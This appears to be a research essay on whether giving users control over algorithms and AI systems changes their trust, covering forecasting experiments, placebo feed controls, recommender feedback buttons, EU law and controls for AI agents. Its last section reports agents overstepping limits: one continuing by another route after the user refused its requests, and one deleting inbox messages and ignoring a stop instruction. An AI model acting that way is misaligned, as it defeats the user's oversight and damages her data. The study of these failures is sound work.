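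People who are able to verify an answer do not always do so. The readers of beer reviews had all the knowledge they needed, but the highlighting gave them a reason to stop reading early. An explanation may also expose only some kinds of error. A heatmap draws attention to what the AI has flagged as a possible defect, but it may leave a worker with nothing to inspect if the AI has missed one.

The idea also needs a more direct test, because these experiments differ in many other ways. The factory workers were doing their own job with an accurate AI, while many of the other participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. A better experiment would give the same people the same AI and two explanations of equal length, only one of which they could check. It would measure how often they followed the AI's right answers and how often they followed its wrong ones.

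## Letting users adjust an output

The argument for control is based on the premises that people hesitate to use a system because they cannot intervene, and that letting them intervene makes them willing to use it. Psychologists have tested these premises mainly with statistical forecasting models, because they can later measure how accurate the model and the user were.

### Why people avoid algorithms that outperform them

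Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion". In its experiments, participants made forecasts for money and chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a human, sometimes themselves. Most of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose the algorithm. Watching it perform should have helped participants calibrate their trust, but those who had done so were much more likely to choose the human, even if they had seen the algorithm make smaller errors. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

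The idea that control might help came from what people believe about algorithms. In a working paper on overcoming algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues note that people expect algorithms to avoid obvious mistakes and weigh facts consistently, but expect humans to learn from mistakes and spot exceptions. Someone with these beliefs may accept that an algorithm is better on average and still worry that it will get the case in front of her wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that her aversion comes from being unable to step in when she suspects an error.

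Lack of control is only one possible reason people avoid algorithms. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review by Burton and colleagues that lists lack of perceived control as one of five causes, along with false expectations and lack of incentives. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also includes a desire for agency among several causes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Designers could address that belief by telling people that the algorithm learns, without giving them any control. So even if control makes people more willing to use a system, this does not prove that lack of control had put them off.

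### What users can change

The simplest control lets users change a single output. A shop manager might raise tomorrow's sales forecast because she knows about a street festival. This helps only if she can recognise which forecasts need changing.

A setting affects every output that follows. The manager might choose how much weight the system gives to recent sales, or which of several models it uses. She no longer has to inspect each forecast, but she has to predict how the setting will affect them. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, people who choose the model and its settings can be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments later. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they may not find the best one.

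Feedback changes the model. For example, the manager can mark forecasts as wrong, and the system learns from her corrections. The benefit may come late, and giving feedback can lower trust. She may also control whether the system acts, by approving each order to suppliers or switching the system off. This can stop a bad order but doesn't improve the next one. This kind of control matters most for AI agents.

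*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) distinguishes *outcome control*, the power to appeal or modify a model's predictions, from *process control*, a say in how the model is developed. Most of the experiments concern outcome control.

### Forecasting students' test scores

The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could also use a statistical model built from the same facts about thousands of students. The researchers told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

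Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error, and anyone whose average error exceeded 25 percentiles got no bonus. At the model's stated average error, a participant who submitted its forecasts unchanged would have earned $2.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to decide, before seeing any of the model's forecasts, whether to use the model or only their own judgement. The fourth group saw all the forecasts and could use them as they liked.

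| Group | What they could do with the model | Chose the model | Average change by those who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Accept all 20 forecasts as they stood | 32% | None allowed |
| Adjust by 10 | Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.71 percentiles |
| Change 10 | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | 5.29 percentiles |
| Use freely | Depart from any forecast by any amount | No choice to make | 8.18 percentiles |

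The group with no control made larger errors than each of the other groups and earned less. They were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model.

This supports the premise that control makes people willing to use a system, but it does not show that control makes them trust it more. The share of people using the model more than doubled. But when Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants after the forecasts how confident they were in the model and how large they thought its errors were, the answers did not differ notably between the groups.

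### Two versions of the same research

The working paper reports four experiments and the published article three, so the same result can appear under different numbers.

| Experiment | Working paper | Published article | Chose the model without control | Chose it with limited control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, 288 people in a laboratory | Study 1 | Study 1 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | Study 2 | Not one of the three | 47% | 75–77% |
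| Student scores with limits of 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 816 people online | Study 3 | Study 2 | 47% | 68–71% |
| Later confidence, 818 people online | Study 4 | Study 3 | Different design | Different design |

The airline experiment complicates the claim that control improves forecasts. Participants estimated how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and could use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Of those who could change ten forecasts by any amount, 77 per cent chose the model, but the group was no more accurate than the group with no control. Some of those who used the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost most of its advantage. People who could change each forecast by at most five ranks were somewhat more accurate than those without control, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

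### Why two percentiles were as good as ten

In the experiment with different limits, 71 per cent of participants chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 5 or up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent did when the limit was 2, compared with 47 per cent when they could not adjust the forecasts. All three groups that could make adjustments had smaller errors than the group that could not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people want some control over the outcome, not greater control.

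This is hard to explain if people want control in order to correct errors. Someone who moves every forecast by 2 percentiles, always in the right direction, can lower the average error by at most 2, from 17.5 to 15.5. Both figures fall in the same pay band, so the improvement would not have earned a larger bonus. With a limit of 10, perfect adjustments could bring the error down to 7.5.

A person who cares only about accuracy will reject the fixed model but accept one she can adjust by up to 2 percentiles only if she expects her own forecasts to be off by between 15.5 and 17.5 percentiles on average. If she expected a larger error, she would already use the fixed model, and if she expected a smaller one, she would still prefer her own forecasts. A limit of 10 should persuade everyone who expects an error between 7.5 and 17.5, a range five times as wide. Yet the limit of 2 raised use of the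 model by 21 percentage points, and the limit of 10 raised it by only 24. Participants also adjusted the model by less than they were allowed to, averaging 1.33 percentiles when the limit was 2 and 5 when it was 10.

People may have been responding to the feeling of control, but this is uncertain because each participant saw only one limit and may not have realised how small 2 percentiles was. Also, with about 200 people in each group, the results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 12 points between the largest and smallest limits. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that a limit of 1 percentile might attract fewer people, or that a limit of 20 might attract more.

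Another of their experiments suggests that the effect has little to do with algorithms. They offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either the model or an earlier participant, and told them that both were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share choosing the model rose from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts rose from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to dislike committing to any advice they cannot change. This fits the finding by Schaap and colleagues that benefits and control matter more to people than whether a human or an algorithm decides.

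### Whether control changes later confidence

To test whether the effect would persist with experience, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts, learn how accurate they had been, and then choose a method for ten more. In the first round, half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged. The others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely.

Before learning their results, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method than those who could not. In the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been unable to adjust it. They also expressed more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves.

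Here control does seem to have raised trust, and relying more on the model was the better choice because it was more accurate than its users. In the second round, people who chose the unadjusted model were off by 18.20 percentiles on average, while those who relied only on themselves were off by 24.50. But everyone had used the same model, so its quality cannot explain the difference in trust. On Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition, the extra trust therefore appears to be unwarranted.

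Participants who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round and got no feedback on their ability. The others may have learned how difficult the task was, which would be a good reason to think better of the model. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning this from the pleasure of having control.

The working paper also reports that control made people more tolerant of errors. After participants learned their results, only those without control became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, although their errors had been no larger. Dietvorst and colleagues presented this tolerance as a benefit, but it could harm calibration, since people whose confidence does not fall after bad results will be slow to notice when a system gets worse. The published article omits the claim. Participants had also seen two other methods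 before they gave their second ratings, so the researchers could not tell whether the results or the comparison had changed their minds.

### When more use would do harm

The extra use in these experiments was beneficial because the model forecast better than its users. Suppose instead that control has the same effect on use whatever the quality of the model. If adjustments leave its accuracy unchanged, then

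change in average error = increase in the share of people using the model × (model's error − user's own error)

In this invented example, users are off by 24 points on their own, and letting them adjust the output raises the share who use the model from 47 to 70 per cent.

| | Good model, off by 18 | Bad model, off by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without control | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Average error with control | 19.8 | 28.2 |
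| Effect of control | 1.4 points better | 1.4 points worse |

The people in the two columns behave identically, and a designer who measured only how many used the model would record the same success.

Fewer people might choose a bad model if they knew how bad it was. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the average error of the model in their studies, and concede that people may refuse a much less accurate one. To choose well, people must also know their own average error, but participants in the first two published studies got no feedback on it before choosing. An experiment that varied both the model's accuracy and the user's control would show whether control makes people less sensitive to accuracy.

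The example also assumes that adjustments don't make the forecasts less accurate. If they added 2 points to the error of everyone using the good model, they would cancel the whole gain, since 70 per cent of 2 is 1.4. An increase that large is realistic. In the second round of the later-confidence experiment, people who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.25 percentiles, about 2 more than those who left it alone, while those who adjusted it within the limit of 10 were off by 17.90. People chose from the methods they were offered, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the size of the limit seems to affect accuracy much more than willingness to use the model.

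Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, came close to isolating the effect of letting people adjust forecasts. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the same task of estimating test scores. Participants chose between a model and another person, rather than between a model and themselves. The two sources gave almost identical forecasts, so people could not become more accurate by switching to the model. Some participants had to accept the forecasts, while others could change them freely.

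Participants who could change the forecasts did so in 63 per cent of cases and made them slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who could not make changes. Yet they were more confident in the forecasts they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41. They changed forecasts that were off by 26 percentiles or more less often than better ones (60 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent), and by smaller amounts.

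This is not surprising, because participants had only the facts that the model had already used, and nothing on the screen showed them which forecasts were bad. Users with information of their own can do better. The working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues describes a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues of experts who adjusted algorithms' forecasts in supply-chain companies. The experts' large adjustments reduced error, but their small ones did not help. A tight limit on adjustments would have blocked the useful corrections and allowed the useless ones.

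### When people prefer algorithms

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants preferred the model to an equally accurate human in 66 per cent of choices even when they could not adjust its forecasts. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised this by only 7 percentage points. Such results challenge the premise that people are generally reluctant to use algorithms.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting.

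Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from which alternative to the algorithm researchers offer. People can prefer an algorithm's judgement to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered forecasts from either the model or another participant, more than half of the participants without control over the forecasts rejected the model's in favour of their own judgement, but even more rejected the other person's. Apparent aversion to algorithms may partly be confidence in one's own judgement.

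Experiencing errors also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller did not confirm algorithm aversion in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, which followed 87 people through a series of forecasts. *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion* (2023), which used three preregistered tasks with 451 people, found that people preferred algorithmic advice overall but were averse to it in some circumstances.

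Under-reliance is still common. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and people at the West Point military academy identified aircraft with the help of advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and did so more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The researchers counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, but that measure alone cannot distinguish a dislike of algorithms from a reluctance to take anyone's advice.

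These findings narrow the first premise, since lack of control seems to deter people mainly when using the system means giving up their own judgement. Being able to adjust the output may do little for users who have no opinion about the answer and are already inclined to follow the system, and these users may be the most at risk of over-reliance.

### Replications with other tasks and other controls

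The finding that people are more likely to use a model when they can adjust its output has held up well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would hire in a given hour. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and participants were told that the model was off by 80 on average. Of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who could not change them. The group that could make adjustments was off by 109.5 bicycles on average, and the group that could not was off by 128.3. A third group, who saw every prediction and could change it freely, was off by 100.0, which was still worse than the model alone.

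Bohlen and colleagues note that 67 people with access to the model's predictions beat it, and take this as a sign that users can correct its weaknesses. This is weak evidence, because about 165 people were able to change the predictions, so around 40 per cent of them beat the model, and some would have done so by luck.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek et al., 2021) compared control over an algorithm's output with control over one of its settings. In the study, 157 students forecast a share price with help from an algorithm that was clearly better at it than they were. Without control, 44 per cent chose the algorithm. This rose to 69 per cent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 5 euros, and to 58 per cent when they could choose how much weight it gave to market sentiment. Only the increase to 69 per cent was statistically significant. The researchers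 conclude that people want the final say over the result, but with about 52 students in each group, the 11-point difference between the two controls could easily be due to chance.

Neither kind of control made the forecasts much less accurate. Students who used the algorithm were off by 13.40 euros without control, 13.52 when they could adjust its output, and 13.30 when they could choose the setting, compared with 18.28 for those who relied on themselves.

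Cheng and Chouldechova found that people became more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm behind it, but not when they could change its inputs. Letting people both influence the model's development and adjust its predictions worked no better than either alone. They ran their studies on two online platforms and had difficulty replicating earlier results. In a fuller account, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) say their findings only partly confirm that control over outcomes reduces aversion to algorithms.

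These tasks all have numerical answers that researchers can check. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) studied hiring, where the right answer is less clear. They asked 181 people to rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job, showed them a rating from a supposed AI system, and let them revise their own. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is the change in a person's rating divided by the distance between their first rating and the advice. If someone first gives an applicant 40 points, sees a recommendation of 80 and changes their rating to 50, the weight of advice is 0.25.

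| What participants were told or could do | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Received the AI's recommendation with no further control | 0.06 |
| Could set the AI's priorities, such as work experience | 0.30 |
| Heard that a colleague had used the AI to reach the recommendation | 0.25 |
| Heard that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the group with verification by a colleague differed significantly from the first group. The result for people who set the priorities narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.0125 (p = 0.023). These two groups had almost the same average, so the results do not show that verification works and direct control does not.

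Verification gives users no power over the system, yet people followed the advice about as closely as those who set the priorities. This suggests that control may work partly by reassuring users that somebody is in charge. In this experiment the reassurance was false, because the colleague did not exist and the recommendations were fixed in advance, whatever priorities participants set.

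## Controls that lower trust, and controls that do nothing

The third premise of the argument for control is that the control has an effect and people use it. In most of the forecasting experiments the effect was obvious, because a participant who moved a forecast by 5 percentiles could see it move. Many controls in everyday products are less direct. A user who marks an answer as wrong or presses "Not interested" can only hope that the system will behave differently later. Using such a control can lower people's trust in a system that has not become worse. People can also be pleased with a control that does not work as labeled.

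### Correcting boxes around faces

In human teams, people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader asks for it and then ignores it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to react to software the same way. They asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces in the photographs.

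Some participants corrected each mistake by deleting a box or drawing a new one, and were told that the system would learn from this between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, so the corrections changed nothing. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for some people in each group, stayed at 80 for others, and fell from 90 to 70 for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

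People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. The effects were modest, with correction accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (η² = 0.049) and 3.5 per cent in estimated accuracy (η² = 0.035). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the effects did not depend on whether the system improved.

The people who corrected boxes did more work than the others and also believed that the system was learning from it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effects of the extra work and the belief. Its first experiment used the same photographs with 107 people and kept accuracy at 80 per cent. Some participants corrected boxes and others only marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, only some were told that the system would update.

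Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Correcting boxes made people more likely to think that the system had got worse over time (η² = 0.037). Honeycutt and colleagues write in their summary that correcting boxes also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was significant in this experiment. The difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The evidence that correcting errors lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment. The new experiment is not an independent check on that evidence, because two of its four groups consist of participants from the earlier one.

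### Choosing words in a text

Two further experiments replaced the photographs with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple classifier guessed the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that most influenced its guess. One group reviewed the results with no suggestion that the system would change. A second group corrected wrong subjects and rated how relevant the highlighted words were. A third did the same and also chose the five words it considered most relevant. The last two groups were told, again falsely, that the system would learn from their feedback.

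The second text experiment repeated the first with students and varied the order of the passages, in case a particular order had influenced the result. The table compares all three experiments from 2026. The system was right 80 per cent of the time in every round of every experiment.

| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
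| Outputs reviewed | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Not significant (p = 0.226) |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
| Change in estimated accuracy over the rounds | Fell (η² = 0.022) | Rose (η² = 0.166) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

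Honeycutt and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the kind of feedback people gave. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means dealing with an obvious mistake. Correcting it takes longer than approving a correct result, so people may remember the mistakes better. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does, which is closer to the kind of control people say they want.

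The part about memory is plausible, but the experiments give less support to the contrast between objective and subjective feedback. Whether a passage comes from a history book is as objective as whether a photograph contains a face, yet people who corrected wrong subjects showed no loss of trust, possibly because choosing the other of two subjects takes much less work than redrawing boxes. People who chose words had more work, but they could revise the words for any passage, not just those the system got wrong.

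Feedback also cannot explain why participants thought the text classifier was improving, because those who gave none thought so too. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to accept the system's reasoning as they saw more of its highlighted words. If so, the perceived improvement came from explanation rather than control. The researchers acknowledge that the text task contained more explanation than the face task, and that they did not vary subjectivity on its own.

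### Whether the changed trust was better calibrated

Honeycutt and colleagues describe the people who corrected boxes in the 2020 study as underestimating the system's accuracy, so control made their trust worse calibrated. Their added distrust was also unwarranted, because both groups had seen the same number of errors and the system's quality cannot explain why one group trusted it less. When people trust a system too much, the same loss of trust might improve calibration, but only by accident.

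The 2020 experiment also comes close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, because it changed the system's real accuracy. Participants noticed the change, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in their ratings of whether the system had improved or worsened. But their final trust did not differ significantly between a system that had just scored 90 per cent and one that had just scored 70. This may be reasonable if they were judging all 90 photographs together, since overall accuracy was the same, but trust formed that way would be a poor guide to how far they should rely on the next result.

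Giving feedback made no detectable difference to trust in the text experiments, so they provide no evidence that it helped or harmed calibration. Over time, people in both tasks perceived a trend that did not exist. Perceiving an improvement could still bring someone's estimate closer to the truth if she started too low, say at 70 per cent, and ended at 80. But she would then have reason to expect 90 per cent next time, and she would be disappointed.

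### A slider that shuffled the feed

The participants who corrected faces and passages were using placebo controls, because their corrections changed nothing. Most did not seem to realise this. In the 2026 face experiment, people told that the system was updating rated their agreement that it correctly used their feedback at 4.71 out of 7 on average. In 2020, people who saw accuracy rise agreed with a similar statement more than those who saw it stay the same. The researchers had planned the improvement, but some participants apparently took it as evidence that their corrections were working.

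Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied placebo controls in *The illusion of control* (2018). They gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "popularity" that put posts in random order. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider. When a post did not fit the setting, participants easily found a reason why it did.

A later paper, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It analysed 762 people from a representative panel of American adults, who browsed a feed for 60 seconds with either no setting, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, or a slider that showed random batches. Satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale between any two groups. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that the 2018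 feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving its slider brought up new posts, which was a real benefit even if their order was random.

Hsu and colleagues also tested four explanations for why a placebo slider might please people.

| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A shuffled feed is more varied | People like a shuffled feed even without a slider | They did not |
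| Clicking is satisfying in itself | A button that only swaps the first two threads raises satisfaction | It did not |
| People value having the option | Satisfaction rises even among those who leave the slider alone | It did not |
| People expect the slider to help | Those who use it feel more in control, and so more satisfied | They did, slightly |

Only 28 per cent of the people with the placebo slider used it, which helps explain why its overall effect was so small. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent, and the working slider did no better. But people chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how far people generally feel in charge of their lives, but they may have missed others.

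Neither study measured trust. They show how a placebo control affects satisfaction, but someone can enjoy a feed more without believing that it will serve her goals, so the effect on trust remains uncertain. The hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues comes closer to measuring trust. People who set the AI's priorities seemed to follow its advice more, even though the settings did nothing, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

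### Buttons that work a little

Real products seldom offer a control that does nothing, but some controls have effects too small for users to notice. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that let them reject recommended videos. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one kind of feedback, or none for the control group. Research assistants and a machine learning model then classified whether later recommendations resembled videos the person had already rejected. Those that did counted as bad recommendations.

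| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people about their sense of control. According to DataEthics.eu, 39.3 per cent felt that the buttons had no effect on their recommendations. Every button prevented some bad recommendations, so strictly speaking they were wrong, although Mozilla concluded that they were right. But someone who would otherwise have seen nine videos like the one she rejected would still see eight after an 11 per cent reduction. She cannot see the feed she would have had without pressing the button, so she cannot tell a weak control from one that does nothing.

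A YouTube spokeswoman disputed the test, saying that Mozilla had not taken account of how the system works and that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. This is a fair objection to treating 100 per cent as the target, since a person who rejects one video about a war may still want news of it. But it also confirms that anyone who presses "Not interested" to get rid of a subject has misunderstood the button, and the label does little to prevent that mistake.

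A recent test of TikTok found a much stronger effect. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of the unseen feed by copying one automated account's viewing history to several others, which then behaved differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account that had never shown any interest in cooking.

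The researchers then ran 15 larger tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not interested" reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did, and in the other five the two worked about equally well. But users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may never find it. A working control that people don't use fails the third premise, just as a placebo does.

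The effect could also wear off. When accounts that had skipped videos on a subject started watching them again, the subject returned in all five cooking tests, four of the five fitness tests and two of the five betting tests. Returns were less common after "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues see these returns as a danger for people trying to break a habit. TikTok could answer that the feed was following the user's latest behaviour. Which view is right depends on whether a person's considered request should outweigh what she watches in a weak moment, and she can't tell from the label "Not interested" which of them will count.

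### What European law requires of recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes some control over feeds compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content, why some criteria count for more than others, and any options users have to change them. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them at any time, directly from where the content appears. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict such things as a person's interests.

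These duties support the argument for control better than a vague feedback button does. A user who switches profiling off can compare the feed before and after for some evidence that the control works. But switching it off does not help a person who wants personal recommendations without videos about dieting, and neither article sets a standard for how well a button such as "Not interested" must work.

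On 6 November 2026 the European Commission challenged TikTok's "For You" feed on different grounds, announcing a preliminary finding that it breaks the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create.

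It followed preliminary findings in February, about features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, and in July, about the protection of minors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. Unlike a duty to offer controls, a duty to reduce risk can protect users who never open the settings, because it can require a safer feed for them.

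### Whether a placebo control is worse than none

The argument against placebo controls is that people act on the control they think they have. The traveller with the booking agent could lose money this way. The agent is right 90 per cent of the time. A right booking is worth 10 euros to her, and a wrong one costs her 190 euros, or 40 if she can cancel it.

| | What she does | Average result per booking |
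|---|---|---|
| No cancellation button | Books for herself | 0 |
| Working button | Uses the agent | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 euros gained |
| Placebo button | Uses the agent | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = 10 euros lost |

Her opinion of the agent's accuracy is correct in all three cases. The placebo harms her because she wrongly believes the button works. Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they feel in control. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people with finer control over who saw their information chose to share more of it. They also describe a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict data to friends but still gave access to the apps those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

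A placebo control can also keep people from finding a solution that works. Someone who believes she has told a feed to stop showing her diet videos has less reason to look for another setting or leave the platform. If she discovers the deception, she may stop trusting controls that do work. Hsu and colleagues suggest that low trust in settings could produce a "nocebo" effect, in which people get less benefit from a control because they expect it to fail.

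Defenders of placebo controls reply that a sense of control is valuable in itself. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts do nothing, and people seem to like having something to press. Medical placebos are a similar case. In a 2013 survey cited by Hsu and colleagues, 76 per cent of people accepted a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable.

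The benefit of a false sense of control may be smaller than this reply implies. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. They tested whether choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, makes people feel more likely to get what they want, and found that it rarely does. Hsu and colleagues' slider also had only a slight effect. These results weaken the claim that a false sense of control does people much good, but they do not rule out every benefit, since a person might still enjoy choosing a ticket without expecting to win.

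The reply is strongest when nothing important depends on the false belief. A pedestrian who presses a button that does nothing still waits for the light, and may even wait more patiently. The traveller, by contrast, hands over her bookings because she believes the button works. Hsu and colleagues allow for rare exceptions even on social media, such as a platform that ignores requests for more diet videos from a user with an eating disorder. They reason that she would approve if she were thinking of her health. That is an argument for protecting her, which the platform could try to do openly.

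Any trust gained from a placebo control, like trust gained from a placebo explanation, is unwarranted because the system is no better than before. Designers may also not need to deceive users. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts even very slightly, so a small control that works may reassure people about as well as a large one.

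## Directing and approving what AI agents do

An AI agent buys tickets, deletes files or sends emails itself, whereas a shop manager can see and adjust a sales forecast before anyone acts on it. A control over an agent therefore protects the user only if she uses it before the action or can reverse the action afterwards. An agent may also take dozens of steps for one request, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones, so the user has to decide when to check the work as well as whether it is right.

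### Five ways to control an agent

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange trains and a hotel for a two-day trip to a conference in Vienna. She could control the agent in five ways.

| Control | What she can catch | What she can still miss | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan | The plan has no return train | The agent books the wrong date | One careful reading at the start |
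| Approve each step | A ticket for the wrong date, before she pays | A return train that the agent never tries to book | A decision at every step |
| Set standing permissions | Any payment above 200 euros | A wrong ticket that costs 90 euros | A few decisions in advance |
| Watch and interrupt | A hotel search in the wrong city | A purchase that takes less than a second | Constant |
| Undo | A refundable room for the wrong nights | A non-refundable ticket, or an email already sent | One check afterwards, before any deadline |

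Most agents reviewed in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the final result. The study's 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way.

Approval works only if users can tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains.

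Refusing an agent's requests may not give users control over what it does either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

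Interrupting an agent can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A permission system can block an action even if the agent disobeys the user's instructions.

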